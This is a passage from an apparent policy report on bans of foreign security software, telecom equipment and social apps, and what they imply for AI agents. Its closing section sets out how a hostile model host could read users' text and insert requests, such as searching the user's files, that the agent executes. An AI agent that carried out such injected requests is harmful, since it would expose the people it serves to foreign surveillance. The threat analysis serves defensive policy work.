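In January 2026, Reuters' *Beijing tells firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software, sources say* reported that Chinese authorities had told domestic companies to stop using security products from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point and CrowdStrike. The sources said officials feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad, much as Commerce had feared with Kaspersky.

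China could easily argue that the rest of the threat model applies to Western security companies. Reuters pointed out that these companies often employ former intelligence officers and work closely with their countries' armed forces, and that their products have sweeping access to customers' networks. American law, notably section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, can also compel some companies to help with surveillance of foreigners, although a court must approve the programme's procedures. Someone who accepts the American argument against Kaspersky cannot easily dismiss the Chinese one just because no one has published evidence of misuse.

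Much less is known about the reported Chinese ban, though. Reuters based its report on three unnamed people and could not establish how many companies had received the instruction, and the two regulators it approached did not respond before publication. Check Point told SecurityWeek, in *Cybersecurity Firms React to China's Reported Software Ban*, that it had received no notification and would keep supporting its customers in China. CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Recorded Future said they did no business there. The list includes so many suppliers absent from China that it looks more like a political signal, or a precaution for the future, than a response to what was running on Chinese computers.

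Industrial policy may be part of the explanation, because Beijing has long wanted to replace Western technology with its own. The firm Natto Thoughts counted more than 5,000 Chinese cybersecurity companies, according to SecurityWeek, and found that all of the top 20 had some connection with the government. A foreign company operating in China might avoid Chinese security software because of those connections. A Chinese program would have the same access as the American one it replaced, but a different government might be able to exploit it.

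### CrowdStrike and the danger without a foreign power

On 19 July 2024, the day before Kaspersky had to stop signing new contracts in the United States, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update to its Falcon program. Airlines grounded planes, hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. China largely escaped because few organisations there used Falcon.

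The update was a small file of detection rules, similar in purpose to the updates that Commerce worried about in Kaspersky's case. CrowdStrike later explained that the new rules expected 21 pieces of input but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have touched. An ordinary program would have crashed alone, but Falcon ran in the kernel and brought down the whole operating system. Some customers had chosen to run older versions of Falcon to avoid this sort of accident, but this did not help them because the setting did not apply to rule files.

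CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

The outage shows how much of the threat remains when the supplier is domestic. The supplier had deep access and could change millions of machines at once, and the damage was enormous even though no hostile government was involved. A ban on foreign security software would not have prevented any of it. Likewise, a ban on Chinese AI agents would not address faults in American ones, which make up most of the prominent agents.

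Other measures would have helped. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing rule files in stages, so that a bad one should reach only a few machines before someone notices, and has given customers more control over when they receive the files. Microsoft has been working on ways to run security programs outside the Windows kernel. These changes would also limit the damage from a malicious update, at least if it caused visible trouble early. They would help less against an update that quietly copied files or stayed inactive for months.

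Outsiders can also take over the access of a supplier that has done nothing wrong. Google's review of the vulnerabilities that hackers exploited in 2023, cited by The Cipher Brief, found that attacks on business technology had increased, mainly because of attacks on security products. Hackers linked to China broke in through one of these products and installed tools that kept working even after the customer had fixed the original weakness. Attackers can also tamper with the software a supplier distributes. *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign* (Arghire, October 2026) reported that someone had repeatedly tampered with a backup program for short periods, so that users received software designed to install a backdoor.

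Foreign control still adds the risk, absent from these cases, that the supplier itself is the attacker. An outsider who exploits a vulnerability may lose access once the supplier repairs it, but a supplier working for a hostile state could put the vulnerability back. It could also choose its victims and hide the malicious change from everyone else. CrowdStrike's engineers spent the days after the outage helping customers recover, whereas customers of a hostile supplier would depend on the attacker to fix the damage.

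## Telecom equipment: control of a network that cannot be fully inspected

The Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE make equipment that carries phone calls and internet traffic. Governments distrust it for many of the same reasons they distrust Kaspersky's antivirus software, but it is much harder to replace. It is installed in thousands of masts, street cabinets and exchanges, and operators expect it to last for years. Britain therefore spent a decade trying to make Huawei's equipment safe enough through inspection, much as Kaspersky later proposed for its own products.

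### Listening in and shutting down

A manufacturer stays involved in a network long after selling the equipment. It supplies software updates, helps diagnose faults and sometimes runs part of the network under contract. If the Chinese government ordered Huawei to help with an attack, the company's engineers could hide a new function in an update, misuse their access during maintenance, or tell Chinese hackers about a weakness the company had not yet fixed.

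An attacker with this access could spy on the network's users or disrupt the network. The best equipment for spying is the equipment that routes calls, stores customers' details or carries out lawful interception (police phone tapping under a warrant). Almost any equipment can be used for sabotage if there is enough of it, because a base station that stops working can cut off nearby phones.

Encryption helps against spying. NCSC (2020), the advice on high-risk suppliers from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that government networks could still run over public networks containing those suppliers' equipment, because government networks have their own security and do not rely on the public network for protection. But encryption does little against sabotage, because encrypted messages still cannot get through if someone switches the network off.

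Burgess (2018) emphasized this second danger in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner*. At the time, Mike Burgess ran the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect Australia's own. He expected power, water and health services to depend on 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, so an attack on the network could do far more than expose secrets. China would probably save a shutdown for a serious crisis, because it would destroy Huawei's business abroad. The absence of such an attack in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that one will never come.

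The NCSC treated Huawei as high-risk partly because the company already had a large share of the British market, Chinese law could compel it to act against Britain, and the Chinese state had carried out cyber attacks on British interests. It also cited Huawei's poor engineering and the threat American sanctions posed to its ability to keep supplying parts. Both problems would be worrying in a supplier from any country.

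### Can a risky supplier stay at the edge?

Engineers traditionally divide a mobile network into a core and an edge. The core checks who customers are, routes their calls and data, and bills them. The edge is mainly the radios that connect phones to the core. For years, Australia and Britain managed the risk by keeping suppliers like Huawei out of the core.

Australia decided in August 2018 that confining high-risk equipment to the edge of a network would no longer work. The Australian Government (2018) said that 5G would gradually move sensitive functions from the well-protected core towards the edge, until there was no distinction between the two. An attacker could then use equipment at the edge to get around the network's defences. The government had found "no combination of technical security controls" that reduced the risk enough. Burgess said his agency had worked with operators and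 manufacturers to find a way to use high-risk equipment in some part of a 5G network, but had eventually advised against using it at all.

The Australian announcement warned operators about suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" that conflicted with Australian law. It named no company, but Huawei soon announced that the rule excluded both it and ZTE. According to the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *2025 5G Security Guidance* (2025), the policy has not changed since, and there is still no list of banned suppliers or countries. Operators must assess each supplier themselves, including that company's own suppliers and any white-labelled technology it sells. The guidance also acknowledges that some exposure to foreign orders may be unavoidable, because a few companies dominate the market for certain components.

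Britain took a different approach in January 2020. The NCSC advised operators to keep high-risk suppliers out of the core and other sensitive functions, but allowed them up to 35 percent of the rest of a 5G network, measured by both traffic and base stations. It also advised operators to keep such equipment away from certain sites important to national security and never to use two high-risk suppliers in one network, which meant not adding ZTE to a network that already used Huawei.

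The British advice defined the core by what equipment does rather than where it is, so Huawei still could not supply a core function that an operator had moved to a computer beside a radio mast. This answers part of the Australian argument, but not the claim that an attacker could start from an ordinary base station and work inwards. The NCSC took it as certain that some attacks would succeed, and wanted operators to build networks that could contain them. The two governments disagreed mainly about whether operators could do that well enough, and neither published tests that would settle it.

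The 35 percent cap also reflected a fear of having too few suppliers. Without Huawei, most British operators would have had to choose between Ericsson and Nokia, and a serious fault in either company's equipment would then have affected more of the country. This is a sensible reason for a cap, but the advice contains no calculation to support the figure of 35 percent.

Britain abandoned the policy within six months, after the United States tightened its sanctions in May 2020. The new rules made it very unlikely that Huawei could keep using American technology to design and make its chips. The NCSC expected the company to redesign its products with unfamiliar tools, which would make them much harder, perhaps impossible, to inspect. In July, the UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the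 end of the year and would have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

Britain ended up with a ban much like Australia's without publicly accepting Australia's argument about the edge. Its stated reason was that it could no longer check what Huawei would sell. This is a good reason to stop buying new products, but it does not fully explain the removal of old ones, because the NCSC's revised advice still covered existing 5G equipment. Heavy pressure on ministers from Washington and from members of their own party may explain why they went further.

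### Ten years of inspecting Huawei's code

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded it, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They could examine the source code (the human-readable text) of Huawei's programs and test its equipment on model networks. They reported the weaknesses they found to the operators, the NCSC and Huawei's engineers.

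From 2014, an oversight board reported on the centre's work every year. The head of the NCSC chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence. The arrangement mostly held up, though it depended on Huawei's cooperation. In the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the auditors noted that the letter giving the centre's director authority over money and hiring lapsed in December 2020 before Huawei renewed it. Huawei was also late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested in 2020, although the board found that this did not affect the work.

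The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) found that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board could offer "only limited assurance", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*.

*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) is the most detailed public account of the flaws in Huawei's equipment. Thirty-eight people completed 39 evaluations of individual products and three of wider systems in 2018. They reported to operators several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, including default passwords, weak encryption and programming errors that could let outsiders crash equipment. Some serious weaknesses remained from earlier versions. Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software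 Security, Development* (2019) adds that Huawei's programmers used unsafe functions and suppressed warnings from their own tools.

Huawei also relied on another company's old operating system, which would soon lose normal support. Programs running on it shared a single area of memory, so a fault in one could affect the others. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board considered this only a proposed budget for activities the company had not yet specified.

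The HCSEC Oversight Board's most politically important finding was that the NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused these defects. They came from poor engineering, and many kinds of attacker could exploit them. Huawei quoted this finding in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019). The finding is good evidence against the idea that Huawei's equipment was full of Chinese backdoors, because skilled inspectors with access to the source code had looked for years. But it does not rule out a few deliberate weaknesses among hundreds of accidental ones, or show what Huawei might do under a future order.

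A more basic problem was also that the inspectors read source code, while network equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable programs that compilers and other tools produce from source code. Huawei built the binaries in China. If its engineers had added something while building them, or had given Banbury different source code, the inspectors could have studied a clean version while British networks ran another.

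The usual remedy is an independent build, which Kaspersky later offered for its own software. The centre would compile the source code it held and explain any differences between the result and the version Huawei had released, a check the board called "binary equivalence". This depends on a build process in which the same source code and tools reliably produce the same result.

Huawei's build process was disorderly. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its outdated tools could produce different results from the same code. The centre could not recreate many of the conditions in which Huawei had built its programs. The inspectors would therefore have struggled to tell whether a difference between two binaries came from the disorderly process or from a hidden function. They got one broadband product to build repeatably, but no British operator could install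 that version because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks did not have.

So the board could not be confident that the inspected code was the code in use. Even its limited assurance depended largely on British experts' fairly good knowledge of the existing equipment's defects, which they would not have had for new products.

Huawei made some progress in 2020. It supplied eight product builds that the centre could match to their source code, and promised to do the same for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from that December. It also fixed the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year. By early 2021 only a quarter of the circuit boards with the old operating system still needed attention. But the HCSEC Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected. Matching a binary to its source code shows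 only that they are the same program, and that program may still be of poor quality.

The 2019 American sanctions reduced the amount of work the inspection centre could do, because the centre was then part of Huawei's British company, which the sanctions covered. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company to keep it running.

### What removal cost

In 2018, the US Congress used its annual defence act to bar federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment. Most large American operators had already avoided it, but some small rural ones had bought it because it was cheap. The FCC later required operators that receive certain federal subsidies to remove it, and Congress set up a fund to reimburse them.

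In September 2020 the FCC estimated that replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. Operators then asked for about $5.6 billion. The FCC approved $4.98 billion of this in 2022, but could pay only about 40% of the approved amount until December 2024, when Congress let it borrow another $3.08 billion. Operators had a year to finish after their first payment, but many needed extensions. Equipment that the government considered an unacceptable risk stayed in use for several years, partly because the government had not paid to replace it.

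In Britain, the move would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by as much as three years, including the effects of the January restrictions, according to *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* (Johnston, 2020). Unlike the American rural operators, British companies had to pay for the work themselves. The order became legally binding only in October 2022, when ministers sent it to 35 operators, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). They kept the 2027 deadline, so the full process will take more than seven years.

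The UK Government was more cautious about fixed broadband. It wanted operators to stop buying new Huawei equipment for full-fibre networks too, but allowed a transition of up to two years because an immediate ban might have left them dependent on a single supplier.

Removing Huawei from American networks did not stop the kind of Chinese spying that the ban's supporters most often described. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine telecom companies, including some of the largest. The hackers reached phone records and, in some cases, the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. They could do this without a Chinese supplier by exploiting weaknesses in other companies' equipment. The ban may still have denied China an easier route in, or the means to shut a network down.

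### From brands to components

Huawei and ZTE have been on the FCC's Covered List of risky equipment since 12 March 2021, according to the copy of the list in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026). From late 2022, the commission refused to authorise new telecom equipment from either company. This left what the FCC called a "component part loophole", because another company could still get approval for a router with a Huawei chip inside.

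In October 2025, the FCC stopped authorising devices that contained modular transmitters from listed companies (FCC, 2025). These transmitters are ready-made radio units that manufacturers build into other products. In July 2026, the commission extended the ban to all "logic-bearing hardware components", meaning parts that process or direct data, such as computer chips, cellular modules and the optical parts that connect fibre cables.

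Under the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the FCC will refuse any manufacturer's device that contains a listed company's logic-bearing part if it would refuse the same kind of device made entirely by the listed company. For companies such as the camera maker Hikvision, whose listing covers only certain uses, the FCC may still approve devices for other uses once it has accepted a plan to prevent the prohibited ones.

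The technical argument is that a chip can compromise all the software above it. Many chips run their own software beneath the device's operating system, where antivirus programs cannot easily scan it. The designer of a malicious chip could use it to copy or redirect data, and the device's owner could not remove the fault with an update. The FCC cites research on tampered chips and real attacks on low-level software to show that this is possible. As with Kaspersky, the argument concerns what a supplier could do. It is weaker for some parts than for others, because a chip that controls a network connection is much more useful to an attacker than one that runs a status light.

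Trade associations objected that "logic-bearing hardware" was too vague and that unclear rules could raise costs and delay new products. The FCC kept the broad category but rejected a much wider ban on components from any company under a foreign adversary's control, because it found too little support for that ban in the comments it had received. The rule applies when a manufacturer seeks authorisation, so nobody has to open up devices already in use. It took effect on 13 October 2026, and Inside Global Tech (2026) reported that the FCC announced its first enforcement action nine days later.

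In March 2026 the FCC added all foreign-made routers to the Covered List, as it had done with drones, except for models that a security department approves. Its existing rules would then have barred software updates, including security fixes, for routers already on sale, so it had to waive those rules. The waiver now lasts until 2029. In June the FCC also let some manufacturers change the parts in existing models, because shortages threatened the supply of home broadband equipment.

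The July order covers only hardware, although one commenter, Chris McGuire, urged the FCC to include software. The commission is now asking whether it should, and whether manufacturers should have to disclose lists of the hardware and software in their devices. Software would be harder to police than chips, since a company can copy another's code and change it, leaving no physical part to identify. Even an extended rule would apply only to devices the FCC authorises, not to an AI agent that someone downloads onto an approved computer.

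## Social apps: data collection and influence over what people see

TikTok has much less access to a device than antivirus software does. Phones keep apps apart, so TikTok cannot read a user's email or alter other programs, and anyone can delete it in seconds. American officials still feared that China could use the app to collect information about its users and secretly change which videos they saw. Politicians usually mentioned these two dangers together, but each requires different evidence and safeguards. For instance, storing users' data in Texas does not stop an engineer in Beijing from changing which videos they see.

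### Gathering information about users

*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court ruling that upheld the American law against the app, cites reports that TikTok collects users' precise location, phone contacts, private messages and viewing history. A draft agreement between the company and the US government also mentioned "keystroke patterns and rhythms". Users who share their contact list also share names, photos, job titles and notes about people who may never have installed the app. Chinese law requires TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to assist intelligence work and to give the Chinese government access to private data.

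Data from a social app becomes more valuable to an intelligence service that can search it. Most people's video preferences are useless for spying, but the service could look for phones that spend every weekday at a military base, then check whom their owners know and whether their private messages contain anything embarrassing. American officials worried that China could track federal employees, collect material for blackmail and spy on companies.

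In the best-documented misuse of TikTok's data, ByteDance employees looked up the data of reporters who had covered the company, including one from the Financial Times and one formerly at BuzzFeed News. ByteDance admitted this in December 2022. The employees compared the reporters' IP addresses, which give a rough location, with those of ByteDance staff to find out who was leaking information, but they failed. Four people lost their jobs, two in China and two in the United States. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* adds that engineers in China had access to American users' data, as internal reporting had shown.

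The episode shows that ByteDance staff could look up chosen individuals and that the company's rules did not stop them, but it is not evidence that the Chinese government asked for anything. Companies elsewhere have done similar things. In 2012, Microsoft searched a blogger's Hotmail account to trace a leak of its own software. But ByteDance has closer links to its government. According to the website Legis1, a firm backed by China's internet regulator owns 1 percent of one of ByteDance's Chinese affiliates and has a seat on its board.

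China could also get much of this information without TikTok. Data brokers compile personal information and will sell it to almost anyone. In 2023 Justin Sherman and colleagues at Duke University bought records on American military personnel, including home addresses, health conditions and financial details, for as little as 12 cents per person. The researchers made some of the purchases through a website with an Asian domain name, and the brokers did little to check the buyers' identity. TikTok argued in court that China was unlikely to demand its data because it had "more effective and efficient means" of getting such information.

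A good objection to the claim that banning TikTok protects Americans' privacy is that other apps sell personal data. A soldier who deletes TikTok but keeps a weather app that sells location data is still easy to track. Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, McBrien (2025) similarly argued in *In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws* that TikTok threatens privacy through its practices but is far from the only company abusing personal data. Congress did restrict some data brokers' sales to foreign adversaries in the same package of laws as the TikTok measure.

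The objection is less convincing as a claim that TikTok would add nothing to what China can already buy or steal. A data broker's file is often out of date, and buying it may leave a record. TikTok collects data from the same account every day, and ByteDance can query that data without approaching another company. How much this would add is a matter of judgement, which the court left to Congress.

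### Changing what people see

TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which ByteDance developed in China, chooses videos for each user based on what they watch, whom they follow and where they comment. If the Chinese government wanted Americans to see less criticism of its policy on Taiwan, an engineer could slightly lower the score the algorithm gives to videos on the subject. Anyone who searched for those videos could still find them. Because every user gets a different feed, an outsider would find it very hard to tell a suppressed video from an unpopular one.

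TikTok has censored subjects that are sensitive in China. In 2019 The Guardian published leaked guidelines that required moderators to remove or limit videos about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. ByteDance said it had already withdrawn the guidelines. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern from outside the company, with mixed success.

In December 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation and works with Rutgers University, counted posts with particular hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. Instagram had roughly twice as many posts as TikTok on pop culture and general politics, but more than 50 times as many on Tiananmen Square and more than 100 times as many on the Hong Kong protests. Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the comparison is seriously flawed because Instagram is several years older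 and was collecting posts on such subjects before TikTok existed. The number of posts also depends on what users upload, which may have little to do with what the algorithm recommends.

A later study by several of the same researchers, published in Frontiers in Social Psychology in 2025, had a better design. They opened new accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and searched for "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" and "Tiananmen". TikTok returned far less criticism of China than the other two. About a quarter of its results for "Tiananmen" favoured the Chinese government, a larger share than on Instagram or YouTube. TikTok's users liked and commented on the critical videos more, so popularity alone does not easily explain why the platform returned so little criticism.

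The researchers also surveyed 1,214 Americans and found that heavy TikTok users had a better opinion of China's human rights record. People who already liked China may have been more willing to use a Chinese app, so this does not show that TikTok changed anyone's mind. The search results are stronger evidence, but a new account's searches are not the same as an ordinary user's feed, and pro-China creators may simply upload more to TikTok. The study gives reason to suspect manipulation but does not show that anyone in Beijing ordered it. The federal appeals court in TikTok's case acknowledged that the government had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, though officials said ByteDance had censored content elsewhere in response to Chinese demands.

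Even proof of manipulation might not justify a ban in a country with strong protection for free speech. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky noted in the ABA Journal that Americans could buy the Soviet newspaper Pravda during the Cold War. The comparison is imperfect, because Pravda's readers knew whose views they were getting, while a TikTok user would not know that a foreign government had changed the feed.

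Domestic ownership does not remove the risk of manipulation. In January 2026, days after mostly American investors took over TikTok's US operation, users accused it of hiding videos critical of President Trump. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed cases of suppression and ordered an investigation, according to Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*. Again, outsiders could not easily tell whether the cause was manipulation or an accident.

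### From government phones to the whole country

During his first term, Donald Trump tried to ban TikTok with an August 2020 order against transactions with ByteDance, but courts blocked the resulting prohibitions because they went beyond his emergency powers. A separate order told ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance challenged it, and the Biden administration spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with the company instead.

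While those talks stalled, Congress took the easier step of protecting the government's own phones with the No TikTok on Government Devices Act of December 2022. The act led to Young's memo two months later.

A device ban can reduce what TikTok learns from official phones, but an employee may carry a personal phone with the app into the same office. The ban also does nothing about the app's influence over the public. The 2022 Act covered only TikTok and its successors, although ByteDance makes other apps. The House of Representatives banned TikTok from its devices in December 2022 but did not start removing four other ByteDance apps, including the video editor CapCut, until the summer of 2024, according to Roll Call's *House to block, remove ByteDance apps from official devices* (2024).

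In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act by large majorities. The act is a market ban that forbids app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok or any other ByteDance app in the United States. Users face no penalty. ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture" before 19 January 2025.

For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that a foreign adversary would no longer control the app, and that the app's American operation would have no "operational relationship" with former affiliates that an adversary still controlled. The law rules out cooperating on the recommendation algorithm or agreeing to share data. The president can also use the law against other large apps from foreign adversaries if they let users create, share and view content. That definition fits social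 networks much better than an AI agent that works privately for one person.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, one week after hearing the case, based only on the concern about data collection. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content must normally pass "strict scrutiny", a test that few laws pass. Preventing China from obtaining personal data has nothing to do with what people say on TikTok, so the Court applied a more lenient test, under which a law must further an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

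TikTok replied that the government's other purpose, preventing covert manipulation, was about content and tainted the whole law. The justices did not decide whether this was true. They held that Congress would have passed the law for data security alone, since the House report focused overwhelmingly on data and no legislator seemed to dispute the risk. The appeals court had gone further and accepted both purposes as compelling.

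The law also forbids cooperation on the algorithm, and the government justified this by concerns about data too. It said that ByteDance trained the algorithm in China on data from American users and had refused to stop. Whoever supplies the algorithm therefore has a reason to keep receiving the data.

The justices deferred to Congress on how likely China was to demand the data. They also held that Congress could act against TikTok without first acting against every other company that collects similar information. Chemerinsky objected that the court never tested whether the danger was real. But the justices refused to consider the government's classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers had not seen, so the public can at least read the record they relied on. They stressed that the ruling was narrow. It would give little support to a government that wanted to ban an AI model for its political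 slant, which researchers have measured in some Chinese models.

### The plan that Washington rejected and partly revived

During the security negotiations, ByteDance had proposed keeping TikTok while putting its American data and code under outside supervision. Under the plan, known as Project Texas, the American software company Oracle would store American users' data and inspect the code, and a separate subsidiary with an independent board would control access to the data. The draft agreement also let the government suspend the app if the company broke certain terms. TikTok carried out part of the plan voluntarily and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it.

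American officials doubted that anyone could detect violations. They told the appeals court that TikTok had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle estimated would take it three years to review. ByteDance would have kept changing the code during that time. British inspectors had spent years reviewing Huawei's much smaller programs and still could not be sure they were looking at the right versions. FDD (2026), a briefing from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, adds that under Project Texas, ByteDance employees could allegedly still see American data and give orders to American staff.

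The January 2025 deadline passed without a sale. TikTok went offline for some hours, then returned when Trump, about to begin his second term, promised more time. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, but Trump kept postponing enforcement for a year. The Department of Justice wrote to Apple that it could keep providing services to TikTok, and "irrevocably" gave up any claims against Apple. During that year the US market ban was law but was not enforced, and the app, its owner and its data practices stayed largely the same.

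On 22 January 2026, ByteDance completed a deal that created a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the deal valued the American business at about $14 billion. The arrangement has a lot in common with Project Texas.

| | Project Texas | Joint venture of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | ByteDance | ByteDance 19.9%, other investors the rest |
| American users' data | On Oracle's servers | On Oracle's servers |
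| Checking the code | Oracle and American officials | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it, Oracle inspects it | The joint venture retrains a licensed copy on American data |
| Advertising and online shopping | ByteDance | ByteDance |

Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 percent of TikTok's U.S. joint venture and manage it, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold another 30.1 percent, Fortune (2025) reported. Americans have a majority on the seven-member board, and the venture decides how to moderate content. ByteDance's share is just below 20 percent, the level at which the law would treat the venture as controlled by a foreign adversary.

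Since the change of ownership, the people who run TikTok's American service no longer answer to a Chinese parent company, so a Chinese official who wanted its data would have to get around them. But ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder, and it wholly owns the companies that run TikTok's advertising and shopping in the United States, as Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* points out. Those companies bring in most of the revenue. Advertising and shopping usually depend on customer data, and the venture's announcement did not explain what data those companies receive.

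ByteDance also still owns the algorithm. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the venture may pay up to half its American profits to license it. Retraining on American data should remove a bias learned from earlier data, but would not necessarily remove a rule written into the surrounding code. Finding such a rule would require the thorough inspection that officials had considered impractical under Project Texas. Oracle, which helps with the inspection, now also owns part of the venture.

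A licence of this kind seems hard to reconcile with a law that forbids cooperation on the algorithm. But the law leaves the decision to the president, and Trump approved the plan in September 2025, four months before the deal closed. FDD warned that the arrangement could expose the new company to legal liability.

The government then relaxed its device ban as well. The 2022 Act prohibits TikTok apps provided by ByteDance or "an entity owned by" ByteDance. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that "owned" means a controlling stake, so ByteDance's 19.9 percent does not count. Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) withdrew Young's memo on 10 August, and agencies may now allow TikTok on their phones.

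Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* argued that the app is plainly a "successor" to the banned one, since users never had to download a new version. The legal advisers' reading is defensible if the new owners really control the app, and the advisers conceded that different facts could change their conclusion. But they took their facts about the safeguards from a letter from the venture's own lawyer. The Commerce Department had refused to rely on a company's internal policies in the Kaspersky case. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at EPIC, told the news site FedScoop that she saw "very little benefit for very high risk" in the change (quoted in EPIC, 2026).

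Congress has had trouble checking the safeguards. More than four months after the deal, Senator Ed Markey complained in a letter to the venture that it had disclosed little about them, though he called the security risk "real" (Markey, 2026). The venture's security chief, Will Farrell, was due to testify to a House committee on 15 September (Rozen, 2026). The company pulled out of an earlier hearing and is now due to attend a public round table on 15 December, Kommersant (2026) reported, citing the news site The Information.

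### What happened when India banned TikTok

India is a better test of a market ban because it enforced one. It blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with China. The government said the apps sent users' data abroad without permission, but the timing suggests that retaliation was at least part of the motive. India was TikTok's largest foreign market, with about 200 million users and roughly 30 percent of all downloads up to that spring. App stores removed TikTok, internet providers blocked it, and the company stopped serving Indian users. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021.

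People kept watching short videos, but on other apps. Indian companies quickly launched or promoted their own, such as Moj and Josh. Instagram began testing Reels, its copy of TikTok, in India nine days after the ban, and YouTube chose India for the first trial of Shorts that September. The two American companies eventually took much of the audience. For the Indian government, this was probably an improvement, since neither company answers to China. But Indians' data still went to foreign companies, whose algorithms still determined what they watched. Some small-town creators with large TikTok audiences had to start again.

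Banned products also came back in other forms. Within a month India blocked 47 more apps, many of them "lite" versions or clones of the original 59. In September 2020 it banned the game PUBG Mobile because of the game's links to the Chinese company Tencent. The next year the game's South Korean owner released an Indian version without Tencent as publisher. The government allowed this version, blocked it in 2022 and then allowed it again. Officials had to keep deciding whether a new name, publisher or owner made an app a different product, much as American lawyers later did with TikTok.

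The ban stopped ByteDance from collecting new data through TikTok in India, but it could not recover the data ByteDance already had. Forbes reported in March 2023 that ByteDance employees could still look up information about Indian users. No public evidence shows whether the ban reduced what Chinese intelligence learned about Indians or changed Indians' opinions of China.

In January 2025, as the TikTok deadline approached, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined RedNote, another Chinese app, some as a joke or protest. Tech Policy Press took the migration as a sign of what users would tolerate. RedNote had no American subsidiary guarding its data and no arrangement with Oracle, so anyone who moved there to escape the ban had less protection from the Chinese government than they had on TikTok.

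## The routes by which an AI agent could serve a foreign power

Across the bans on Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok, governments cited five routes by which a product could serve a foreign power. The supplier could collect what its product handled, change the product through updates, build something harmful into it before selling it, or stop supporting it. Outsiders could also exploit the product's weaknesses. All five routes can exist in an AI agent, but they run through different parts of it, which may belong to different companies. An agency that removes one part may therefore leave most of the routes open.

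### The host reads the documents and writes the answers

Encryption protects an agent's data on the way to the host, but an ordinary host has to decrypt the data before the model can process it. In this respect a foreign host is more dangerous than Huawei's network equipment, which could carry encrypted messages without decrypting them.

DeepSeek (2026) tells users in its privacy policy that it stores their personal data in China, keeps what they type for as long as they have an account, and may share it with public authorities. The Department of Homeland Security relied partly on this policy in its order of July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the order also cites the Chinese state's broad authority over private companies' infrastructure and warns that what federal employees type could yield "actionable intelligence".

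Poor security at the host can expose the same text to everyone else. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that in January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public. It held more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys.

Besides reading what the agent program sends, a host produces the text that the program treats as the model's decisions. A hostile host could therefore insert a request to search the user's files for a particular name. The agent program would normally run the search and send the results back to the host, as with any other request.

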